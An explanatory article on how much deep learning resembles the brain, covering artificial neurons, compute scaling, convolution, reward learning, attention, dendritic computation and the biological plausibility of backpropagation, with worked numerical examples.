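# How far deep learning is modelled on the brain, and how much of its progress comes from compute

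## What is being claimed about brains, compute and progress

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators, speech recognition and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Its programs are called artificial neural networks, and textbooks, journalists and many researchers describe them as modelled on the brain. Some also credit deep learning's success to its resemblance to the brain.

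Others think deep learning only slightly resembles the brain and that the resemblance gets too much credit for its progress. They say today's systems outperform earlier ones mainly because developers now use far more computation to build them. To judge between the two accounts, it helps to know what a neural network does, which is simpler than its name suggests.

### How a neural network works

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. A photograph goes in as the brightness of each of its dots, and what comes out might be one number for "cat" and another for "dog". In between sit the units, or artificial neurons, each of which performs a short calculation. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f:

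output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input were 3 instead of 1, the total would be −1.5 and the output would be zero. In Zettlemoyer's university lecture slides, *NN review and Neural LMs*, one slide has the words "This is in your brain" and the next introduces the artificial unit with "this is not in your brain".

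Developers arrange the units in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the one before as its inputs. "Deep" means that there are many layers. The nonlinear function f makes depth useful by letting later layers build on earlier ones. Without it, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that in a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

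The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. If the unit above should have produced 1 but produced 0.5, and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 0.25. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each adjustable number, which is −2 for the first weight and −1 for both the second weight and the bias. The negative signs mean that raising any of the three would reduce the loss, and the first weight has the steepest slope because its input is the largest. If training changes each number by 0.05 times its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss, the weights become 0.6 and −0.95 and the bias becomes 0.55. The output then rises to 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.04.

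Training consists of a very large number of these small corrections, made over many examples. In a network with many layers, a procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes together. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they store whatever the network has learned from its training data. Large models have billions of parameters.

### Language models, and what it costs to train them

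A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), the average token covers about 4.56 bytes, a little less than a typical word, since an ordinary English letter or space takes one byte. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weight the parts of the input that matter most to the prediction.

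Developers train these models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of data, much of it from the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge, which post-training then shapes towards the behaviour developers want. They may train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that people prefer, or reward correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

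Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, though the word can also refer to the chips and data centres themselves. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total as two FLOPs. The count does not depend on the hardware's speed.

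For a standard transformer there is a handy estimate, which *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) gives as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

About two of the six operations are for making the prediction, and the other four are for calculating how to correct the weights. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to published models, including Qwen3-8B, whose 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens give about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly sixty times as much. "More compute" is a less simple cause than it sounds, because under the formula, doubling either the parameters or the data doubles the compute. A model trained with more compute is therefore usually larger, trained on more text, or both.

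Researchers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of doctorate-level science questions. Scores can mislead if the questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. Bengio and colleagues also describe a wider "evaluation gap" between performance on tests and usefulness in real work. A claim about what drives benchmark progress is therefore narrower than a claim about what would make a machine as capable as a person.

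### Three meanings of "brain-like"

The claim that deep learning resembles the brain can mean at least three different things, and people arguing about it often switch between them.

The claim that deep learning is modelled on the brain can be about *origin*, meaning that somebody took the idea from biology. The artificial neuron is an example. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, trace the word "neural" to a simplified model of the biological neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. They add that modern use in language processing "no longer draws on these early biological inspirations".

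A likeness of *mechanism* is stronger, because it requires the system to work as a brain works. Biological neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) note in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that even very active neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second. A chip whose circuits exchange sparse spikes shares this part of the brain's mechanism, even if its designers knew no neuroscience and only wanted to save electricity. Spikes alone would not make the chip clever, since it would do nothing of interest if its connections were set at random.

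Likeness of *outcome* means that the trained system resembles the brain, whether or not it was modelled on it. *Deep learning comes full circle* (Collins, 2018) reported research by the psychologist Daniel Yamins in which certain AI systems turned out to mimic the brain's inner workings "although not explicitly designed to do so". Collins took this to suggest that AI and human minds have converged on the same approach to solving problems. That may be right, but it is a further inference. Different methods can give the same answer, as when a schoolchild and a pocket calculator both get fifty-six for seven times eight. Similar internal activity is better evidence of a common method, but it can also arise because both systems had to pick out the same features of the same pictures.

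So none of the three guarantees either of the others, and evidence for one of them has to stand on its own.

### The two claims

The first claim is that modern neural networks have weak biological grounding. It is mainly about how the networks work, and less about where the idea for them came from. Some of the clearest support comes from scientists who want that grounding to be stronger. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which draws on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) argued for AI informed by neuroscience. They wrote that the two fields have been only loosely connected and that current AI models are "not biologically, cognitively, or developmentally plausible". The *International AI Safety Report* has also become more careful in its wording. The 2025 edition defined a neural network as a structure "inspired by the human brain", and the 2026 edition describes the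 inspiration as "loose".

By contrast, Zador and colleagues begin, "Neuroscience has long been an essential driver of progress in artificial intelligence". The 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of modern deep learning. They point to convolutional networks, a design for image recognition that followed studies of the cat's visual cortex, and to reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, which they trace to research on animals. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, an essay on the history of the field, goes further and calls reverse-engineering the brain "the most direct path" to replicating intelligent behaviour.

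Much of this is compatible with the first claim. Zador and colleagues argue about where ideas came from and predict where good ones will come from next. They concede that neuroscience now often guides AI through findings that are decades old, and that exchange between the fields is far less common than it was. The main disagreement is over the word "essential". Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed the same history and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain while "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction", from AI to neuroscience. The prediction also faces a practical obstacle. *What comes after transformers?* (2024) quotes the complaint that researchers do not yet know enough about the brain "to use it as a guide".

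The second claim is that compute, not human-like learning, drives progress on benchmarks. Human-like learning means learning continually, from little data, through action and social contact, and generalising widely from a few examples. The claim starts from Bengio and colleagues' statement that the past decade's advances in capability have largely come from larger training runs.

The contrast between human-like learning and compute leaves out a third possible source of progress. Engineers also improve their methods in ways that neither draw on biology nor simply add compute. They remove duplicates from the training data, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and find designs that reach the same score with less compute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of benchmarks. Some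 of that gain may still come from compute, since GPT-5 can spend more of it working through a problem when somebody uses the model. Even so, the example suggests that showing benchmark gains owe little to human-like learning is not enough to show that they come from compute.

The candidate causes also overlap. A better method may have a biological origin, in which case some of the credit given to engineering belongs to neuroscience. Or its main merit may be that it lets developers use more compute effectively. The effects of the method and the compute then multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the result between them. The first claim could also be true and the second false, if clever engineering with no biology in it turned out to explain most of the gains.

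### Why it matters

People predict what AI systems will do from their beliefs about what those systems are. *Hands-On Deep Learning Architectures with Python* (Liu and Mehta, 2025), a programming manual, says that to get the brain's intelligence into a machine, "you need the machine to mimic the brain!" The reverse inference is that an intelligent machine must be mimicking the brain, and so will presumably think, learn and want as a person does. Someone who reasons this way may expect a model that passes a chemistry exam to have a chemist's common sense, or to learn a new job after a week of watching. They may also attribute human motives to it, such as ambition, loyalty or a fear of being switched off.

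Each step in that chain moves from one kind of likeness to another and needs its own evidence. The steps are easy to miss when a language model converses fluently, and Zador and colleagues remark on how readily people attribute "intelligence, agency, and even consciousness" to such a model. Nor does working quite unlike a brain prove that a network cannot resemble a person in other ways. If outcome does not depend on mechanism, such a network might still come to reason like a person in some respects, or pursue something that looks very much like a goal.

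## What artificial neurons and network designs take from biology

The artificial neuron descends from the 1943 model of McCulloch and Pitts, who treated nerve cells as logical switches. Their neuron takes inputs that are either 0 or 1, and its output is also 0 or 1. In today's notation the rule is

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, otherwise 0

where θ is the threshold. If a unit has two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it switches on only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, either input is enough (OR). McCulloch and Pitts chose the connections by hand. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 kept the threshold but set its weights by learning from examples. Modern units replace the all-or-nothing step with a graded function f, whose slope shows the training procedure which way to adjust each weight. The threshold survives as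 the bias, with its sign reversed.

This ancestry is real, but it proves little about how a machine works, since ordinary laptops share it without being brain-like. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay on the parting of AI and neuroscience, notes that John von Neumann outlined the modern digital computer in a 49-page report in 1945. That report cited only one work, the paper by McCulloch and Pitts.

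### What the artificial neuron leaves out

A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, many of them on a tree of fine branches, the dendrites. The signals change the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage near the cell body reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike down its output fibre, the axon. A standard simplified model that keeps some of this behaviour is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural network designs, give an equation for it that amounts to

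τ · dV/dt = −(V − E) + R · I(t)

V is the membrane voltage, E its resting value, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. Whenever V reaches the threshold, the model produces a spike and V drops back to a reset value.

In one example, τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and the voltage resets to rest after each spike. A steady current that would eventually hold the voltage 20 millivolts above rest brings it to the threshold in 20 × ln 4, or about 28 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. With a current 50% stronger, it fires about 72 times a second. With a current half as strong as the first, the voltage never reaches the threshold and the neuron stays silent. The firing rate is therefore zero up to a certain input and then rises, much like the function f that replaces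 negative totals with zero. On this reading, an artificial unit's output stands for a firing rate.

This interpretation fails when the timing of spikes matters. If each incoming spike raises a neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts, two that arrive together raise it by 20 and make the neuron fire. If the second arrives 20 milliseconds later, the effect of the first has decayed to 3.7 millivolts, so the total is only 13.7 and the neuron does not fire. An artificial unit that received only the number of spikes would give the same output in both cases. It also keeps nothing from one calculation to the next, whereas a neuron's voltage still reflects earlier inputs. Al Mubasher and Awad note that cortical neurons can repeat their spike timing reliably, and that information may lie in how soon the first spike comes or in which neurons fire together.

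The standard unit omits a good deal more:

- **Cell types.** Units in a layer usually differ only in their weights. By contrast, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, open by describing "the great diversity of its cell types" as one of the features that chiefly distinguish the cerebral cortex. Biological synapses also come in excitatory and inhibitory types, which determine whether an input pushes the neuron towards firing or away from it. An artificial weight can cross from positive to negative during training.
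- **Chemical modulation.** Substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how strongly whole groups of neurons respond, and how readily their synapses change, while the wiring stays the same.
- **Dendrites.** An artificial unit adds all its inputs in one place. In a real neuron the effect of an input depends on where it arrives and on what its neighbours are doing.

Engineers had a good reason for these omissions. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that reducing the neuron to a weighted sum makes learning practical on a large scale. The omissions matter only if neurons use the missing features to compute, and there is direct evidence on how much dendrites add to a neuron's computation.

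### How much one neuron can compute

A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, the operation "one or the other, but not both". Its threshold must be above zero so that it stays off when both inputs are off. Each weight must be at least as large as the threshold so that either input alone switches the unit on. The two weights together therefore exceed the threshold, and the unit also switches on when both inputs are on. Artificial networks solve this problem with a second layer.

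Some real neurons seem able to compute exclusive or (XOR) on their own. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which certain electrical signals in dendrites were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it grew stronger. A branch with this property can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a human cell whose upper dendrite behaves this way, while the region around the cell body computes an ordinary OR.

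In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) set out to measure a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. The neuron was a computer simulation, published by Hay and colleagues in 2011, of a pyramidal cell, a common type of large cortical neuron, from the part of a rat's brain that deals with touch. The simulation included the cell's branching shape and 12 ion channels (pores that let charged particles through) in each segment of dendrite. Beniaguev and his colleagues fed random spikes into its synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes every millisecond. They then trained artificial networks to predict that output from the same input.

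In the first test, a network with a single hidden unit copied a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses almost perfectly, scoring 0.997. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one, so guessing would give 0.5. The pyramidal cell was much harder to copy. A long search through networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer produced no good copy. A temporal convolutional network, which slides the same filters along the input's recent history, copied it well. With seven layers of 128 channels, it scored 0.991 on spikes and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage.

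Beniaguev and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on the activity of its neighbours. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which allows inputs to combine over time. When the researchers removed the NMDA current from the simulation, an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied the cell just as accurately. NMDA receptors therefore accounted for most of the depth needed, but not all of the difficulty, because a single hidden unit was still not enough.

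*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in the journal *Neuron*, reports that a network needs five to eight layers to copy one cortical neuron. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Seven layers of 128 channels make 896, so the figure is roughly the number of channels in the copying network.

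That count depends heavily on the network doing the copying. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves called their measure an upper bound, since a smaller network might do as well if somebody could find it. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* observes that their results had nearly levelled off at four layers. The larger revision came from Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, who used the same simulated data but gave the copying model slowly fading internal memories, as a real neuron has. They compared the number of parameters each model needed for accurate spike prediction:

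| Copying model | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory model | 53,000 |
| The same model with inputs grouped into branches | 8,000 |

The figure falls more than a thousandfold from the first row to the last, although the neuron is the same. Much of the convolutional network's size seems to have been needed to reconstruct the recent past, which a model with memory can store. Spieler and colleagues' model still needed between 10 and 20 memory units, and its accuracy fell sharply when they simplified how the inputs were combined. There is therefore good evidence that a cortical neuron does far more than take a weighted sum, but little to support equating it with any particular number of artificial neurons.

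A neuron can also be hard to imitate without being good at computing. A network might need thousands of units to predict where the drops from a fountain will land, but that would not make the fountain a powerful computer. ELSC acknowledges that future work must find out which of these capabilities the brain uses. In Beniaguev and colleagues' picture, the neuron also differs from a deep network because experience changes only its input synapses, while its "hidden layers" are fixed features of the cell. A brain would then contain many small built-in networks that it cannot retrain the way engineers retrain theirs. Rat neurons also may not be a reliable guide to human ones. In simulations, human neurons from the upper cortex could sustain about 25 independent NMDA spikes (local surges in the dendrites) at once, compared with 14 in the rat.

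A better test is to build networks from more complex neurons and measure their performance. Spieler and colleagues' model beat the original transformer on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with very long inputs, and scored over 70 per cent on one task that many transformer-based models could not learn. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of these neurons and varies the memory units inside each neuron separately from the number of neurons. This separates two uses of a network's resources, making each neuron more complex and adding more neurons. Developers of mainstream systems have overwhelmingly chosen to add more neurons, and have looked for further improvements in how the neurons connect.

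### Convolution

Among the standard ways of connecting units, convolution has the best claim to a biological origin. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes how spots of light and dark produced no response until they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the moving shadow of the slide's edge.

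Hubel and Wiesel distinguished two types of neuron, simple cells and complex cells. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes a simple cell as having separate light and dark regions in its receptive field, the part of the visual scene to which it responds. Most simple cells respond best to an edge or a set of stripes at a particular angle and in an exact position. A complex cell also responds best to a particular angle but keeps responding when the stripes shift. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that simple cells feed complex cells, which in turn feed cells that respond to more elaborate patterns.

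*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned this proposal into a working network. Its "S-cells" detect a feature at a particular place, as simple cells do. Each "C-cell" receives signals from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring places, and responds strongly if any of them does. A small shift in the image therefore makes little difference. Fukushima stacked these pairs of layers until the last C-cells responded to a whole shape wherever it appeared. He hoped that such a model would give "a powerful clue" to how the brain recognises patterns, and he also had in mind machines for reading printed characters.

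His network needed many detectors for each feature, one for every position. He assumed that they all had identical input weights. Without the details of his particular cells, the calculation is

output at position n = f( Σ w(v) · x(n + v) + b )

where the sum runs over the offsets v within a small patch. The weights w depend on the offset but not on the position n, so the network applies the same small pattern of weights everywhere. This is convolution as the term is used in deep learning. On an image of 100 by 100 dots, a five-by-five patch fits in 9,216 positions. Separate detectors would need 230,400 weights, while shared ones need 25. Sharing also means that a feature the network has learned in one corner of the image is available in every other corner.

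In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Samuel Gershman argues that weight sharing contradicts Hubel and Wiesel's recordings. The simple cells they recorded had receptive fields that differed in shape and symmetry, and ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. In one sample, 36 cells responded to only one eye and nine responded to either. Hubel and Wiesel later found that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze. According to Gershman, this departure from biology made the design practical because it left far fewer weights to learn.

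A convolutional layer contains many different filters, and only the copies of one filter have to match, so a mixture of shapes among neighbouring cells does not in itself contradict the comparison with the cortex. The growth of receptive fields away from the centre of gaze is harder to reconcile with it, since it means that the cortex does not repeat the same detectors across the whole scene. It is also unclear how separate synapses could keep the same strength while learning. In the neocognitron, the most active S-cell changed its weights and the program copied the change to every other S-cell in the group. Fukushima wrote that it was not known whether real synapses organise themselves under such a condition, or how they could.

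Engineers took a substantial part of the design of convolutional networks from the visual cortex: small receptive fields, detection of features followed by tolerance of shifts in their position, and features built up in stages. Weight sharing and the training method came from the demands of the task. That method, backpropagation, made the design useful when Yann LeCun and colleagues applied it to a convolutional network for recognizing handwritten digits in 1989.

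### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology than to the study of neurons. In Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments, dogs that repeatedly received food after a signal came to salivate at the signal alone. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from the difference between the outcome they expect and the one they get. Their model treated each trial as a single event, so it did not explain how a prediction could spread from the food back to earlier moments. The temporal-difference (TD) rule, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, does so by comparing successive predictions:

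δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the reward the learner predicts from situation s onwards, s′ is the next situation, and r is any reward received on the way. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less, and α sets how fast the learner learns. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than predicted.

Suppose a bell is followed by a pause and then by food worth 1, with γ at 1, α at 0.5 and all predictions starting at zero. On the first trial, the food produces an error of 1, which raises the value of the pause to 0.5. The bell's value stays at zero because the pause still had no value when the bell rang. On the second trial, the step from bell to pause produces an error of 0.5, which raises the bell's value to 0.25. After many trials, both values approach 1 and the food produces no error. The error now occurs when the bell rings, because nothing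 predicts the bell. If the food then fails to arrive, the error at the time it was due is −1.

Recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys show a similar pattern. The neurons fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the animal has learned that a signal precedes the juice, the burst comes with the signal instead, and if the juice fails to arrive, firing drops at the time the juice was due. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected this pattern to TD learning in a 1997 paper, nine years after Sutton's. The algorithm therefore helped to explain the brain and cannot have come from this discovery.

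Gershman doubts that even the behavioural experiments gave Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto the idea. The two published a major paper on conditioning in 1981 and returned to the subject in a 1990 publication centred on TD learning, which drew on largely the same experiments. Gershman argues that if the data had been such a powerful source of inspiration, the 1981 paper should already have included the rule. The difference by 1990 was that researchers had worked out the mathematical structure of learning from reward.

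The comparison shows that the experiments were not sufficient, but they may still have been necessary. Sutton and Barto wanted to explain how animals learn as well as to build machines that do, and conditioning experiments gave them results that a good learning rule had to reproduce. Rescorla and Wagner had also proposed learning from prediction errors sixteen years before the TD paper. So research on animal learning arguably deserves part of the credit, though the discoveries about dopamine came too late to contribute.

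### Attention

The transformer dates from 2017, when Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*. The name suggests a mental faculty. The operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network represents each token as a list of numbers. It uses weights learned in training to calculate three more lists from each one: a query, a key and a value. These lists form the rows of the tables Q, K and V, and d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results to give a score. A high score means a good match. The softmax function turns the scores for each query into positive shares that add up to 1. Each token then receives an average of the values, weighted by those shares.

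Suppose a model is processing "it" in a sentence that mentions a cat and a mat. The query for "it" scores 4 against the key for "cat" and 2 against the key for "mat", and d, the length of the query and key lists, is 4. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 2 and 1. Softmax raises the constant e to each of these powers, giving 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum. If these were the only two candidates, "it" would receive 73 per cent of the value for "cat" and 27 per cent of the value for "mat". The scores are divided by √d because longer lists tend to produce larger scores. Without this step, softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one token, and the slopes that training relies on would be close to zero.

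Attention in a transformer differs from what psychologists usually mean by the word. A person at a noisy party follows one voice and misses most of the others, because the brain can process only some of what reaches it and selects according to goals and expectations. A transformer layer scores every pair of tokens it is allowed to compare. It gives some pairs little weight, but not because it lacks the capacity to process them all. The Transmitter's essay makes a similar distinction between assigning a strength to the relation between words and using expectation or will to change how information is processed.

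Attention also relies on a calculation that the essay calls "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons". An ordinary layer multiplies the network's current activity by stored weights, which correspond loosely to synapses. Attention instead multiplies one set of activities by another. Queries and keys both depend on the current text, so the strength of the link between "it" and "cat" exists only for this sentence. A transformer also keeps earlier tokens available as part of its input, while a brain has to carry the past in its own changing state. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers attach a position signal to each token.

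Even so, *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Macpherson, Churchland and colleagues, 2021) lists transformers among recent efforts to narrow the gap between artificial and biological networks. *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation* (James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens, 2022) gives a stronger argument for a connection. The hippocampus is a brain region important for memory and navigation. In rodents, it contains place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. Whittington and his co-authors gave a transformer a position signal that updated itself with each movement, and trained it to predict what it would encounter next in a simulated space. Some of its units came to behave like place cells and grid cells.

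They also showed that the modified transformer is closely related mathematically to existing models of the hippocampus. The core of the relation is easiest to see without softmax. Suppose a network stores each memory as a value v paired with a key k, by adding the product vkᵀ to a table of connection strengths M. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows when the units on both sides are active together. Presenting the network with a query q then gives

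Mq = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

A network can compute attention, except for the normalisation, by storing keys and values as changes in its synapses and then passing a query through them. The output is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This avoids multiplying two activities directly, which would be awkward for neurons. Neurons could plausibly carry out this version if their synapses change fast enough.

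The result makes attention seem closer to biology than its formula suggests. However, it applies to a transformer with an unusual position signal on a spatial task, and it compares that transformer mainly with theories of the hippocampus. Whether the hippocampus performs this calculation remains open. Researchers found the link five years after the transformer was invented, so it played no part in the invention.

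### When engineers and brains arrive at the same idea

The best-known argument for neuroscience as a source of ideas is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, with Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. One of their examples is DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games, which stored its experiences and trained on them again later. They compared this to the hippocampus, which replays recent activity during sleep and rest. But Long-Ji Lin described the technique for learning machines in 1992, two years before the classic recordings of replay in sleeping rats were published in 1994. Neuroscience may well have encouraged DeepMind to use the idea, but that is a smaller contribution than supplying it.

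More recent histories go further back. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* (2025) credits Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who argued in the late nineteenth century that the nervous system consists of separate cells through which signals travel in one direction. The review connects his work with the directed, layered structure of artificial networks, and the looping circuits described by his student Rafael Lorente de Nó with later ideas about feedback. The general claim is surely right, since McCulloch and Pitts could hardly have described a network of neurons if biologists had still believed that the nervous system was one continuous web. But many of the review's links are parallels between an idea in biology and a later one in computing, which do not establish that the second came from the first. The review also acknowledges that the two fields are now clearly separate and that many AI researchers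 work only with algorithms and mathematics.

Biological features can also return after engineers have removed them. Al Mubasher and Awad describe this as a recurring pattern, in which memory, continuous time and spikes reappear in designs that began as simple input–output functions. The Transmitter's essay is more critical of the revival of networks with internal memory, noting that they often rely on operations that are easy for a digital computer but have no clear counterpart in neural circuits.

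Gershman's deeper objection is that researchers cannot derive a principle from brain recordings alone. They need a theory to decide which details matter and should be copied. Many of those theories came from outside biology, including information theory and the mathematics of waves that vision scientists use. The usual reply is that the inspiration was only meant to be loose. Gershman accepts this but warns that if it is loose enough, the claim of inspiration has almost no content.

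He proposes looking for convergence instead. If engineers adopt an algorithm because it solves a problem, and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for anyone who wants to build human-like intelligence. Such agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient, and he warns researchers against reducing the brain to a single score and optimising for it. Hassabis and his co-authors had made much the same point, which they called validation, when they argued that neuroscience could also inspire new algorithms. The two sides agree more about what neuroscience can do for AI now than about what it did in the past.

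Convergence is convincing only to the extent that the two searches were independent. A convolutional network's resemblance to the visual cortex is weak evidence of this kind, because Fukushima built some of it in. A subtler problem arises when neuroscientists take their hypotheses from AI, as Gershman says they often do, because people who look for a particular algorithm are more likely to find it. TD learning does well on both counts. Sutton developed the rule without the dopamine data, and Schultz had seen the firing shift from the reward to the signal before anyone interpreted it as a TD error.

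Even that agreement covers only part of a system. DeepMind's Atari player used a TD error to measure the error in its predictions, but it made those predictions with a convolutional network and adjusted the weights by backpropagation. It is much more doubtful that the brain uses backpropagation than that it uses TD errors.

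## How networks learn, and whether brains could learn that way

To correct a network, training has to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. This is the credit-assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it with the chain rule of calculus. One input x, one hidden unit h and one output y are enough to show how:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h

The example leaves out the biases and the function f. Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and the correct output is 3. Then h is 0.5 and y is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, it starts at 2, and its slope with respect to the output is the error itself, 1 − 3 = −2. The chain rule extends this slope to the two weights:

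slope for w₂ = error × h = −2 × 0.5 = −1

slope for w₁ = error × w₂ × x = −2 × 2 × 1 = −4

If training moves each weight by 0.1 times its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss, w₁ becomes 0.9 and w₂ becomes 2.1. The output rises to 1.89 and the loss falls to about 0.62.

A deep network repeats the same step from the last layer to the first:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) × f′(aₗ)

Here δₗ is the list of errors for the units in layer l, Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the table of weights into the next layer, used in reverse, and f′(aₗ) is the slope of f at each unit's total input. Backpropagation finds the slope of the error for every weight in one backward sweep. A program could also find these slopes by changing one weight at a time and running the network again, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion runs for a single correction.

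### What a brain would need

Calculating the slope for w₁ requires the value of w₂, which a computer reads from memory. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a synapse from the hidden neuron to the output neuron, and synapses generally carry signals in only one direction. The error would have to return through a second connection, whose strength would also have to be 2 and change whenever w₂ changed. The difficulty of keeping the two strengths equal is called the weight-transport problem. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular, and Stephen Grossberg raised the problem in 1987, followed by Francis Crick in 1989.

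A related objection is that a synapse has access only to local information, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins. The slope for w₁ also depends on an error at the output and, in a deeper network, on all the weights in between. Al Mubasher and Awad consider this the most important constraint. Some brain signals, including dopamine, reach many synapses at once, but von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues point out in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) that such chemicals spread slowly and imprecisely. In the example, a broadcast of "−2" would reach both synapses without indicating that a change in w₁ has four times the effect of a change in w₂.

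Backpropagation also needs errors to travel separately from ordinary activity. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) counts this among the serious objections, because known feedback connections in the brain change the activity of the neurons they reach. Firing rates also can't directly represent negative errors, because they are never below zero.

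The backward sweep also can't start until the forward calculation has finished, and the network has to keep h until the error arrives. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with neural circuits, which run continuously without clearly separate phases for acting and learning. By the time an error reached a neuron in the visual cortex, that neuron might already be responding to something else.

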